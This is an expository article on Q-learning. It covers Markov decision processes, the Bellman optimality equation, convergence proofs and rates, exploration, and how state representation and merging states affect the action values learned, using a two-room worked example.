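# Q-learning and state representation: how the input shapes the action values an agent learns

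## States, actions and action values

Q-learning is an algorithm that learns by trial and error how good each available action is in each situation. Christopher Watkins set it out in his 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. On the web page *PhD Thesis*, Watkins says the thesis introduced reinforcement learning as learning to control a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them.

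For every state and action, Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward still to come, and the agent can pick the action with the highest estimate. In its original form, Q-learning stores each estimate as a separate entry in a table. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that these entries approach the correct values, given enough experience. Few problems of interest fit in such a table. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, put the number of states in backgammon at about 10²⁰. With so many states, the agent has to treat some of them alike, perhaps by merging them, describing them with a few features or passing them through a neural network. This choice of representation changes the values the agent learns and can make them better or much worse.

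### The decision problem

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov decision process by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step the agent takes an action in its current state, receives the reward and moves to the next state according to the transition rule. Watkins and Dayan allow the reward to be random, in which case r(s, a) is its mean.

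The Markov condition is that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto read this as a restriction on the state, not on the process, so anything in the past that makes a difference to the future belongs in the state. Powell, in *State variables*, gives the example of a price that depends on the previous three prices plus some noise. The state is all three of those prices. People tend to call today's price the state and the other two "history", but a forecaster who knows only today's price cannot work out the odds for tomorrow's.

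Most of what follows uses a very small decision process as its example. An agent begins in a start room, where it can go "up" or "down". Going up gives a reward of 0 and leads to room 1, while going down gives a reward of 1 and leads to room 2. In either room the agent can "take" or "leave", and both actions end the episode. Taking gives a reward of 10 in room 1 and 2 in room 2, and leaving gives 0 in both. Transitions and rewards are deterministic, and the discount factor is 0.9.

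The quantity the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on with each one shrunk by γ for every step of delay:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Going up and taking gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going down and taking gives 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps away has lost just over half its weight. The discount factor can also change which action is best. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent should go down to collect the reward of 1. Going down remains better until γ reaches 1/8, where the two routes tie. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, since a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9.

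A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Formally, π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Two functions measure how well a policy does:

- V^π(s), the state value, is the expected return from starting in s and following π.
- Q^π(s, a), the action value, is the expected return from taking action a in s first, whatever π would have done there, and following π afterwards.

State values and action values both depend on the policy. If the agent chooses between "take" and "leave" with equal probability, room 1 is worth 5 and room 2 is worth 1, so going up from the start is worth 4.5 and going down 1.9. The difference between policies can be much larger. Sutton and Barto give the example of a five-by-five grid in which leaving one special cell gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent four cells down, bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. Under a policy that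 moves at random, the special cell is worth 8.8, less than its immediate reward of 10, because the agent is likely to hit the edge afterwards. Under the best policy it is worth 24.4, because the agent walks straight back and collects the 10 again every fifth step.

Q* (read "Q-star") is the action value when the agent behaves optimally after the first action. In the two-room example, an optimal agent chooses take in both rooms, so Q*(room 1, take) = 10 and Q*(room 2, take) = 2, while leaving either room is worth 0. Therefore, **Q*(start, up) = 9 and Q*(start, down) = 2.8**. We judge any learner in this example against these true values.

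Once an agent has Q*, it can act optimally by taking the action with the largest value in its present state. This is the greedy policy for Q*. State values alone would not be enough. An agent that knew only that room 1 is worth 10 and room 2 is worth 2 would still need to know which door leads where and what reward each one gives. There can be several optimal policies, for instance when two actions tie, but Watkins and Dayan point out that the Q* values are unique. A learning algorithm therefore has a single target.

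### The Bellman optimality equation

Q* obeys an equation that carries the name of Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the possible next states according to the transition rule. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. For the start room, the equation is 9 = 0 + 0.9 × max(10, 0).

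Q* appears on both sides of the equation, and in the grid this makes the equation circular, because the value of the special cell depends on the values of cells from which the agent walks back to it. Value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess for Q*, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. It converges because each round shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times what it was.

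If two tables of values differ by at most d at any entry, putting both through the right-hand side of the equation gives tables that differ by at most γd. The rewards are identical, so they cancel. In any next state, the best values in the two tables differ by at most d. Averaging over next states cannot increase this maximum gap, and the factor γ then multiplies it. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. The equation leaves Q* unchanged, so if one table is Q*, the other's error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times its initial size.

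In the two-room example, starting from a table of zeros, the rounds go as follows.

| State and action | Reward | Next | First guess | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, up | 0 | room 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| start, down | 1 | room 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| room 1, take | 10 | end | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| room 1, leave | 0 | end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| room 2, take | 2 | end | 0 | 2 | 2 |
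| room 2, leave | 0 | end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Largest error* | | | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The first round cuts the largest error from 10 to 9, a factor of exactly 0.9. An agent that acted on the table at this point would wrongly go down, because the 10 in room 1 is not yet reflected in the values at the start. One more round makes the values exact, since no episode here lasts more than two steps. In the grid, where the agent can go round forever, the error never reaches zero, but 75 rounds from a table of zeros are enough to bring it below 0.01. Chen and colleagues stress that the number of rounds depends on the discount factor and the starting error, not on the number of states. The work in each round does grow with the number of states.

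Value iteration needs the transition rule and the rewards in advance. Q-learning doesn't, because it updates from single experienced steps instead of an average over possible next states. The guarantee that the error shrinks also assumes that each entry can be updated without changing the others. This isn't true of a learner that merges states or computes its values from shared weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

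### Four things called "the state"

The s in all these formulas stands for the state, a word that people use in practice for at least four different things. Powell, who has collected definitions from Bellman onwards, once asked the probabilist Erhan Cinlar what a state variable is and got the answer "that which cannot be defined". The term is easier to define for learning agents, because the four meanings form a chain and one well-documented system, the deep Q-network (DQN), has all of them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained DQN to play seven Atari 2600 games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

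The **state** is everything about the present situation that affects future rewards and transitions. An Atari game's state is small. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software that runs these games for research, the console's working memory holds 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits. Apart from a few registers in the chips, this memory is all that changes as the game runs.

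The **observation** is what the agent receives. DQN had no access to the console's memory and saw only the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours. Stored pixel by pixel, one screen image takes about 235,000 bits, some 230 times as many as the console's memory holds, yet it can omit information that the memory contains. For example, a still frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) uses an observation function to map states to observations. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this function returns the state unchanged, so the agent sees the state itself.

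The **input encoding** is the set of numbers the learner receives as its observation. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four, so the network received 28,224 numbers at a time. In their theory, the state is the entire sequence of past screens and actions, which makes the problem a Markov decision process, but the network received only those four frames.

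The fourth meaning involves a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable constants called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In a Q-network, the final layer has one output per action, which is the estimated value of that action. Training consists of gradient steps. Each step compares an output with a target, calculates how changing each weight would affect the squared error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Suppose the whole network is one weight, w = 1, that multiplies its input. For input 2 it gives 2, and the target is 5. The squared error is 9, its slope with respect to w is −12, and a step of 0.05 times the slope moves w to 1.6. The output for input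 2 rises to 3.2, closer to the target. Unlike an update to a table, which changes only one entry, this step also raises the output for input 1, from 1 to 1.6, although it used no data about input 1.

The **learned features** are the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the outputs. The 2013 DQN had 256 of them, and each action value was a weighted sum of the same 256 features plus a constant. The number of actions ranged from 4 to 18, depending on the game.

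The literature uses "state representation" in confusingly different ways. Mnih and colleagues use it for the network's input, while Echchahed and Castro use it for the output of a learned encoder. Both write the mapping as φ, but for Mnih and colleagues φ is a fixed procedure for shrinking images, while for Echchahed and Castro it is a function the agent has to learn.

The two-room example has the same four levels. The states are the start room, room 1 and room 2. The observation might be a sign on the wall that names the room. If the two rooms look the same, the agent observes only that it has left the start, so it has one value for "take" in both rooms, although the true value is 10 in one and 2 in the other. With a sign, the input encoding could be a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the current room's position and 0 elsewhere, or a single number, which is 0 for the start, 1 for room 1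 and 2 for room 2. Both encodings distinguish the three rooms, but the single number puts room 1 halfway between the other two, which corresponds to nothing in the task. Even if rooms 1 and 2 have distinct inputs, a network could give them almost the same features, and its last layer would then compute almost the same values for both unless its weights were very large. If two situations have the same input, the network gives them the same action values, whatever its weights.

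## The Q-learning update and its convergence

Watkins came to Q-learning through an interest in how animals learn. After trying and failing at Cambridge to formalise Piaget's theories of children's intelligence, Watkins was working on expert systems at a Philips laboratory in Surrey in 1987. At a workshop in California that year, Richard Sutton gave Watkins some reprints, including a 1983 paper with a simple algorithm that learned to balance a pole. Watkins recalls, on a web page called *Reinforcement Learning*, looking for a theory to explain why the algorithm worked and finding one in the company library, in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming by Bellman and Dreyfus.

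The methods in that book start from a complete description of the decision process. Watkins asked what an agent could do if it did not know the process and met its states one at a time. His answer was incremental dynamic programming, in which the agent does the calculation in small pieces as it gains experience. Q-learning was the simplest method of this kind. In the abstract of his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), Watkins stresses that an animal could learn this way without a model of its environment and with only short-term memory of situations and actions.

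The thesis also sketched a proof that the method works. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, got in touch to point out that the sketch did not show convergence with probability 1. This kind of convergence means that the runs of experience in which the table fails to settle on Q* have a total probability of zero. A weaker kind makes a large error unlikely at any given late moment but allows large errors to recur occasionally in every run. The 1992 paper by Watkins and Dayan proved convergence with probability 1.

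### The update

After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation with two substitutions. It uses the one next state that occurred instead of the average over all possible next states, and the current table instead of Q*. The second substitution is called bootstrapping, which means updating an estimate towards a target that contains an estimate.

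The full algorithm is short:

1. Fill the table with starting values, for example zeros.
2. Observe the current state s and choose an action a. A common rule is ε-greedy, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest entry otherwise.
3. Take the action, receive r and observe s′.
4. Update Q(s, a), counting the maximum as 0 if the episode has ended. Leave all other entries alone.
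5. Go back to step 2 from s′, or from a new starting state if the episode has ended.

In the two-room example, suppose the table starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the first two episodes begin in room 1, where the agent chooses take both times. The first reward of 10 moves Q(room 1, take) from 0 to 5, and the second moves it to 7.5. The third episode begins in the start room, and the agent goes up. The target is 0 + 0.9 × max(7.5, 0) = 6.75, so Q(start, up) rises from 0 to 3.375, toward its true value of 9. If the agent now experiments and leaves room 1 with nothing, Q(start, up) stays at 3.375, because the update used the best entry for room 1 and not the action the agent then chose.

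### On-policy and off-policy learning

SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the update with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. In the episode above, the agent's next action was "leave", whose entry is 0, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 and Q(start, up) stays at 0. Rummery and Niranjan published this rule in 1994 as "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning". According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *SARSA*, Sutton suggested the current name, which stands for the state, action, reward, state and action that the update uses.

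*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) divides a learning algorithm into a behaviour policy, which chooses the actions, and an update rule, which changes the estimates. An algorithm is **off-policy** if its update rule can work independently of how the behaviour policy chooses actions. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of acting optimally, even while the agent acts at random. An **on-policy** algorithm such as SARSA estimates the value of the behaviour policy, including its exploratory moves.

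The two rules can therefore settle on different values from the same kind of experience. If the agent always chooses between "take" and "leave" by coin flip, SARSA's entries for the start room tend to 4.5 for up and 1.9 for down, while Q-learning's tend to 9 and 2.8. Both rules rank up above down here, but exploration can also change which action is best. Singh and colleagues give a three-state decision process in which, at γ = 0.9, one action in a certain state is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 to an agent that never explores. If the agent makes exploratory moves half the time, the first action becomes the worse one, 58.6 against 58.8, because it leads to a state where a careless move loses a lot of reward. Which values are preferable depends on whether the agent will keep exploring once it is in use.

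SARSA can still reach Q*, but only if its behaviour policy becomes greedy in the limit while trying every action infinitely often. One such policy explores with probability c/n on the n-th visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1. These probabilities shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so the agent never stops exploring.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem of Watkins and Dayan covers decision processes with finitely many states and actions. It states that every entry converges to its Q* value with probability 1 under these conditions:

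- The table has a separate entry for every state and action.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The rewards are bounded, meaning that none is larger in size than some fixed number.
- For each state and action, the step sizes at successive tries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

Most applications violate the first condition, and Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

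Watkins and Dayan concede that the second condition is strong but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, give a simple example of what goes wrong without it. Every state has one action, every reward is 1 and γ is 0, so every true value is 1. If the agent leaves a state and can never return, that state's entry stops changing, so for some initial tables the error never disappears, whatever the step sizes.

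The theorem places no other condition on the behaviour policy. A step need not even begin in the state where the previous one ended. This is why the two episodes that began in room 1 were valid, and why an agent can learn from a record of someone else's actions.

The step-size condition requires the steps to shrink, but not too fast. Suppose that the reward for taking in room 1 is random, 20 or 0 with equal odds, so that the true value is still 10. With a constant α of 0.5, each new reward moves the entry halfway to 20 or halfway to 0, so it never settles, and in the long run it varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 5.8. With α = 1/n at the n-th try, the entry is the average of all rewards so far, which does settle on 10. But with step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and a fixed reward of 10, an entry that starts at 0 approaches 5 instead of 10, however often the agent tries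 the action.

Many implementations use a single step size for all state-action pairs, based on the total number of steps. The original proofs count the tries of each pair separately, so they do not directly cover this version. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved that it converges, using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This was the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges with probability 1. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, a range that Zhang attributes to the proof technique. The behaviour policy must stay fixed, be able to reach every state-action pair from every other, and not return to pairs only at regular intervals. The two-room example fails this last requirement if each episode restarts at the start room, because the agent is then back there at every second step. The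 1992 theorem does not rule out such regular returns.

### Why the estimates settle

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, treat Q-learning as value iteration with noise. Each target splits into two parts:

target = (average target, given the current table) + noise

The average target is what one round of value iteration would compute for that entry. By the contraction argument, it differs from Q*(s, a) by at most γ times the largest error anywhere in the table. The noise is the sampled target minus the average target, and it arises because the reward and next state are random. Its average is zero, whatever happened earlier.

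Suppose no entry is off by more than 10 and γ is 0.9. Every average target is then off by at most 9. As the agent keeps updating an entry, the weight of its starting value shrinks to zero because the step sizes have an infinite sum, and the noise averages out because their squares have a finite sum. After enough updates, every entry is off by less than, say, 9.5 and stays that way. The average targets are then off by at most 8.55, and the entries eventually come within about 9.03 of their correct values. Each stage lowers the bound on the error by another 5%, so the error goes to zero. A stage ends only when even the least-visited entry is within the new bound, so the agent must never stop trying any action.

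Jaakkola and colleagues point out that the position of the maximum matters. In the Bellman equation for Q*, the maximum is inside the average over next states, so a single observed next state gives an unbiased sample of the quantity the agent needs. In the corresponding equation for state values, the maximum is outside the average, so taking the maximum of a few noisy samples would give a number that is too high on average. Q-learning still overestimates to some extent because the entries inside its maximum are themselves noisy, and this has led to several variants of the algorithm.

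Watkins and Dayan prove convergence differently, using an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience, and the cards sit in order on top of a bottom card that holds the starting values. To play an action in some state, the player goes down the stack to the first card with that state and action, then flips a coin whose chance of heads equals the card's step size. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state written there, keeping only the cards below. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value, and the game ends.

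For the two-room example, the stack has two cards for taking in room 1 and one above them for going up. A player who goes up has a one-in-two chance of moving to room 1 with the two lower cards. Taking there gives a reward of 10 with probability 3/4, since only two tails in a row lead to the bottom card. The best play is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 7.5 = 3.375, which equals the table entry. Watkins and Dayan prove that the optimal values of the card game equal the table entries at every stage. As the stack grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real process, and so do its optimal values. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, wrote this argument out in full for students, using only one outside result, a theorem on noisy averages that goes back to Robbins and Monro in 1951.

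### How fast they settle

The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. In 1997, Szepesvari gave a bound for step sizes of 1/n in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*. When γ is above 1/2, the error after t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^(R(1−γ)), or as √(log log t / t) if that is slower. R is the probability of trying the state-action pair tried least often, divided by the probability of trying the pair tried most often. At γ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.1 even if the agent tries every pair equally often, so halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many steps. If the agent tries the most frequent pair twice as often as the least frequent, halving it takes about a million times as many.

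The step sizes are largely to blame. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with steps of 1/n the learning time can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and that steps of 1/n^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, make the growth polynomial. A room with a single action, which pays nothing and leads back to the same room, is enough to see why. The true value is 0. If the entry starts at 1, each target is γ times the present estimate, so the error feeds itself through bootstrapping. These are the numbers of updates it takes to bring the entry down to 0.1:

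| Step size at the n-th update | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | about 5 billion | about 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1/n^0.8 | about 4,900 | about 230 million |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | 90 | 900 |

Step sizes of 1/n give every past target equal weight, including the early ones, which the agent computed from action values that were still badly wrong. The schedule in the last row reduces the weight of those early targets much faster.

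Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how much experience Q-learning needs with well-chosen steps. They assume a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state and action in each round, and rewards between 0 and 1. To bring every entry within ε of its true value, Q-learning needs a number of samples on the order of

(states × actions) / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

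up to logarithmic factors. Earlier analyses had a fifth power of 1 − γ. The fourth is as good as it gets for Q-learning, because Li and colleagues also built a process with four states and two actions on which it needs that many rounds. It is still worse than necessary. Methods that first estimate the transition rule and then solve for the values need only a third power, which makes them cheaper by a factor of about 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. With one action per state, where there is nothing to maximise over, Q-learning matches the third power, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to overestimation.

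The bound is also proportional to the size of the table, so better step sizes cannot make the tabular method practical for a game as large as backgammon.

*Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) models the error as a system that switches between linear rules as the greedy policy changes. It derives the convergence rate from the fastest growth that any sequence of switches could produce. The paper does not claim better bounds for every problem.

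### Exploration

Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, but the update rule does not specify how to choose actions. An agent that always acts greedily can fail even in the two-room example. If its action values start at zero and it happens to go down first, Q(start, down) becomes 0.5 while Q(start, up) stays at 0. The agent then goes down every time, earns at most 2.8 per episode, and never discovers the 9.

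Starting with values that are too high avoids this trap. If every entry begins at 20, going down lowers that action's entry to 19.5, so the agent tries up next. It keeps switching to whichever action has the highest estimate until the estimates fall to realistic levels. Watkins warns that this makes an agent "pathologically exploratory", which does no harm in a small problem but is undesirable in a large one.

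Watkins illustrates the difficulty with a grid of 500 by 500 cells, containing a bar-shaped puddle where all rewards are negative and a small rectangular target. An agent that reaches the target restarts from a random cell. The behaviour policy is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, and the starting values are below the true ones. Halfway through learning, the values are still spreading slowly outwards from the target, since each update passes information back by only one step. Random exploration makes the learned region grow in fingers, an instability that Watkins calls common in reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that where a lucky move extends the region, greedy choices lead the agent back along the same route and strengthen it, while the cells on either side keep their low starting values.

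A second map, of how often the agent visited each cell, shows what Watkins calls "path habits", frequently used routes through the middle of the grid that are not the best ones. The theorem guarantees that these habits eventually disappear, since an ε-greedy agent never stops trying other moves, but it doesn't specify how long that takes. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning is only half an algorithm and that the other half is the control of exploration.

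Most of the rate results assume a fixed behaviour policy, but an ε-greedy agent's policy changes as its table does. Nanda and Chen obtained a rate for a changing policy that mixes random choice, with weight ε, and a softened greedy choice, which makes higher-valued actions more likely but none certain. They call this "on-policy" Q-learning because the agent gathers its own data, although the update rule is still the off-policy one. They assume only that some policy can get from any state to any other. The experience needed to reach accuracy ε′ still grows as 1/ε′², as it does under a fixed policy.

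Weak exploration, however, increases the experience needed much more. In Nanda and Chen's bound, the amount of experience grows as (number of actions / ε) to the power 4r + 2, where r is roughly the number of steps within which the agent could get from any state to any other. On Watkins's grid, r would be in the hundreds, so the bound is far too loose to predict anything there. It does make the trade-off explicit, since more randomness speeds up the learning of Q* but keeps the agent's own behaviour further from optimal, however accurate its table becomes. The proof relies on the softening, and Nanda and Chen knew of no finite-time analysis of plain ε-greedy, the rule Watkins used on the grid.

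## Which states can be merged without spoiling the action values

An agent that cannot afford a table entry for every state can let several states share one. A **state abstraction** is a function φ that assigns each state s to a group φ(s), usually with far fewer groups than states. The agent keeps one entry per group and action, and the Q-learning update becomes

Q(φ(s), a) ← Q(φ(s), a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(φ(s′), a′) − Q(φ(s), a) ]

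When states are merged, whatever the agent learns in one applies to all of them. This shrinks the table and reduces the experience needed to fill it. But merged states can no longer have different action values, so the accuracy of those values depends on how similar the states were.

### Five degrees of likeness

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Markov decision processes), by Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), sorts earlier proposals into five classes according to what grouped states must have in common. The table below lists the classes from strictest to loosest. The middle column describes a room that the agent could merge with room 1 of the two-room example under that row's condition, but not under the stricter condition one row up. The last column gives the results that *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, lists for Q-learning.

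| What merged states share | A room that could join room 1 | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|
| For every action, the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group | Taking pays 10, leaving pays 0, both end the episode | Converges to Q* |
| The same action values under every policy | Taking pays 1 and leads to a room that pays 10 whatever the agent does; leaving pays 0 | Converges to Q* |
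| The same Q* values | Taking pays 1 and leads to a room where the agent can take 10 or leave with 0; leaving pays 0 | Converges to Q* |
| The same best action, with the same value | Taking pays 10, leaving pays 5 | May never settle, but its greedy policy is optimal |
| The same best action | Taking pays 2, leaving pays 0 (this is room 2) | Can settle on values whose greedy policy is not optimal |

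The condition in the top row is usually called **bisimulation**. It compares only single steps, but the comparison includes which groups those steps lead to, so whether two states can be merged depends on how the other states are grouped. Suppose the two-room process has a red copy and a blue copy, and the colour affects nothing. The agent can merge each red room with its blue copy. Merging only the start rooms would break the condition, because going up would lead from one to the red room 1 and from the other to the blue room 1, which would be in different groups.

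Bisimilar states have equal Q* values, as value iteration from a table of zeros shows. After one round, two merged states have equal entries because their rewards are the same. Their entries remain equal in every later round because both states lead to each group with the same probabilities, and all members of a group had equal values in the round before. The groups therefore form a smaller Markov decision process, to which the theorem of Watkins and Dayan applies directly.

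Under the third condition, the merged states may give their shared entry different targets until learning is complete. Taking in room 1 always gives a target of 10. In the other room, the target is 1 plus 0.9 times the agent's current estimate for the room beyond, so it starts at 1 and rises to 10 only as that estimate does.

Under the fourth condition, the conflict over the worse action persists throughout learning. Leaving gives a reward of 0 in one room and 5 in the other, so the shared entry for "leave" is a running average of the two. That average keeps moving if the agent alternates between longer and longer stretches, mostly in one room and then mostly in the other. But it never settles above 5, while the entry for "take" settles at 10, so the greedy choice is right. With a fixed behaviour policy, the agent visits the two rooms in stable proportions, and the average settles too.

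Looser conditions for merging states allow much smaller tables. Walsh and colleagues use a grid world in which the state consists of the agent's position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, every position corresponds to 10,000 states. Merging states with equal Q* values removes the counter and leaves 100 states per position. Merging states with the same best action and the same value for it also removes the colour, leaving one state per position. Merging all states that share a best action removes Y too, but planning with only X then gives a suboptimal policy.

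Checking whether two states have equal Q* values requires knowing Q*, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Walsh and colleagues therefore propose solving a few small versions of a task, noting which variables mattered, and ignoring the other variables in larger versions.

### Merging the two rooms

Merging states that have the same best action can stop Q-learning from finding the optimal policy, even when the agent could still follow that policy after the merge. In the two-room example, "take" is best in both rooms, so an agent that merges them can still go up and then take, which is optimal, but Q-learning does not find this policy.

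Let p be the share of the "take" updates that come from room 1. With suitable step sizes, the shared entry settles on the average reward:

Q(merged room, take) = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

Leaving pays 0, so the best entry for the merged room is 2 + 8p, and the entries for the start room become

- Q(start, up) = 0 + 0.9 × (2 + 8p)
- Q(start, down) = 1 + 0.9 × (2 + 8p)

Both actions lead to the same group, so their learned values differ only by their immediate rewards. Down's value is therefore exactly 1 higher than up's for any p, and the greedy agent goes down and earns 2.8 instead of 9.

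| Share p of updates from room 1 | Q(merged room, take) | Q(start, up) | Q(start, down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.6 | 8.64 | 9.64 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 2.16 | 3.16 |
| *True values* | *10 in room 1, 2 in room 2* | *9* | *2.8* |

An agent that picks its first move at random goes up with probability p = 0.5. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 goes up only when it explores and happens to pick up, so its p is 0.05. In the top row, the agent learns from the record of an expert who goes up 95% of the time, but its action values still favor going down. More data or smaller step sizes would not help in any of these cases.

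As ε shrinks towards zero, so does p, and the learned value of going down approaches its correct value, 2.8. The agent's estimates then match almost everything it experiences. When it occasionally explores by going up, it still ends with a reward of 10, but in the merged table this looks like chance variation in a room where the reward is usually 2.

This is an example of **aliasing**, giving the same representation to states that need different values or actions. The two rooms need the same action, and the greedy choice inside the merged room is correct. The mistake occurs one step earlier, in the start room, because bootstrapping carries the merged value back there. An agent that always takes, and uses the whole return of each episode as its target, gets a return of 9 after going up and 2.8 after going down, so it ranks the two actions correctly despite the merged rooms. Walsh and colleagues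 note that methods that search directly among policies may also work with this kind of merging.

### Where merged values settle

The merged rooms are an instance of a general result by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*. The result assumes a fixed behaviour policy that tries every action in every state and keeps returning to all states. In the long run, each state s in group x then contributes a fixed share, w(s | x, a), of the updates to the entry for group x and action a, and these shares add up to 1.

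An update made in state s has an average target that depends on the reward and transitions of s. Averaging again over the group gives the value towards which the shared entry moves, so the entry can settle only where it equals that average:

Q(x, a) = Σₛ w(s | x, a) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(φ(s′), a′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation of a smaller decision process, whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over each group. Because the shares add up to 1, the extra averaging cannot widen the gap between two tables, so the contraction argument for value iteration still works and the equation has exactly one solution.

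It is harder to prove that Q-learning reaches this solution, because the transition probabilities depend on which state in the group the agent is in, and therefore on how it got there. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan divide the experience into long batches. In a long enough batch, the observed rewards and transitions are close to their long-run averages, so a single update per batch is almost a round of value iteration on the smaller process. The difference between updating once per batch and updating at every step vanishes as the step sizes shrink, so Q-learning converges with probability 1. The result also covers soft merging, in which a state belongs to several groups with fixed probabilities and its value is the weighted average of theirs.

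The shares depend on the behaviour policy, so the learned values do too, unlike with a full table. Two agents with the same merged table and unlimited experience can end up with different values because they behaved differently while learning. The theorem does not directly cover an ε-greedy agent, whose policy keeps changing. In the two-room example this does not affect the outcome, because down is the greedy action for every p.

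*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control Under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* gives a more general convergence theorem and characterises the limit. One application is rounding a continuous state, such as a position, to a finite set of values, which also merges states.

The learned values stop depending on the agent's behaviour if all states in each group have the same Q* values. When the table holds those values, the average target is the same for every state in a group, so it does not matter how often the agent visits each one. Majeed and Hutter (2018) prove in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* that Q-learning then converges to Q*, provided that the agent keeps returning to every group. The groups need not form a Markov decision process, and there can be infinitely many underlying states, since the proof treats each full history of the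 agent's experience as a separate underlying state. Each update is a noisy step of a contraction that depends on the agent's history, but all these contractions shrink the distance to the table of Q* values, so their order does not matter.

Majeed and Hutter also call the condition necessary. It is necessary for convergence to Q*, because a merged table cannot represent Q* if states in the same group have different Q* values. Without the condition, Q-learning can still converge to other values, as in the merged rooms, or choose the right actions, as in the fourth class.

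One of Majeed and Hutter's test cases has four states, a single action and γ = 0.9. States A and B form one group, and C and D the other. The agent stays in its group half the time from A but always leaves from B, so the probability of leaving depends on the state, not just the group. The reward is 0.24 in A and zero in B, which gives both states a long-run value of 4.74. C and D both have a value of 5.26. Q-learning started from estimates of 8 and 3 and converged to these values. The example was constructed to make the values within each group match exactly, which would be unusual in a practical task.

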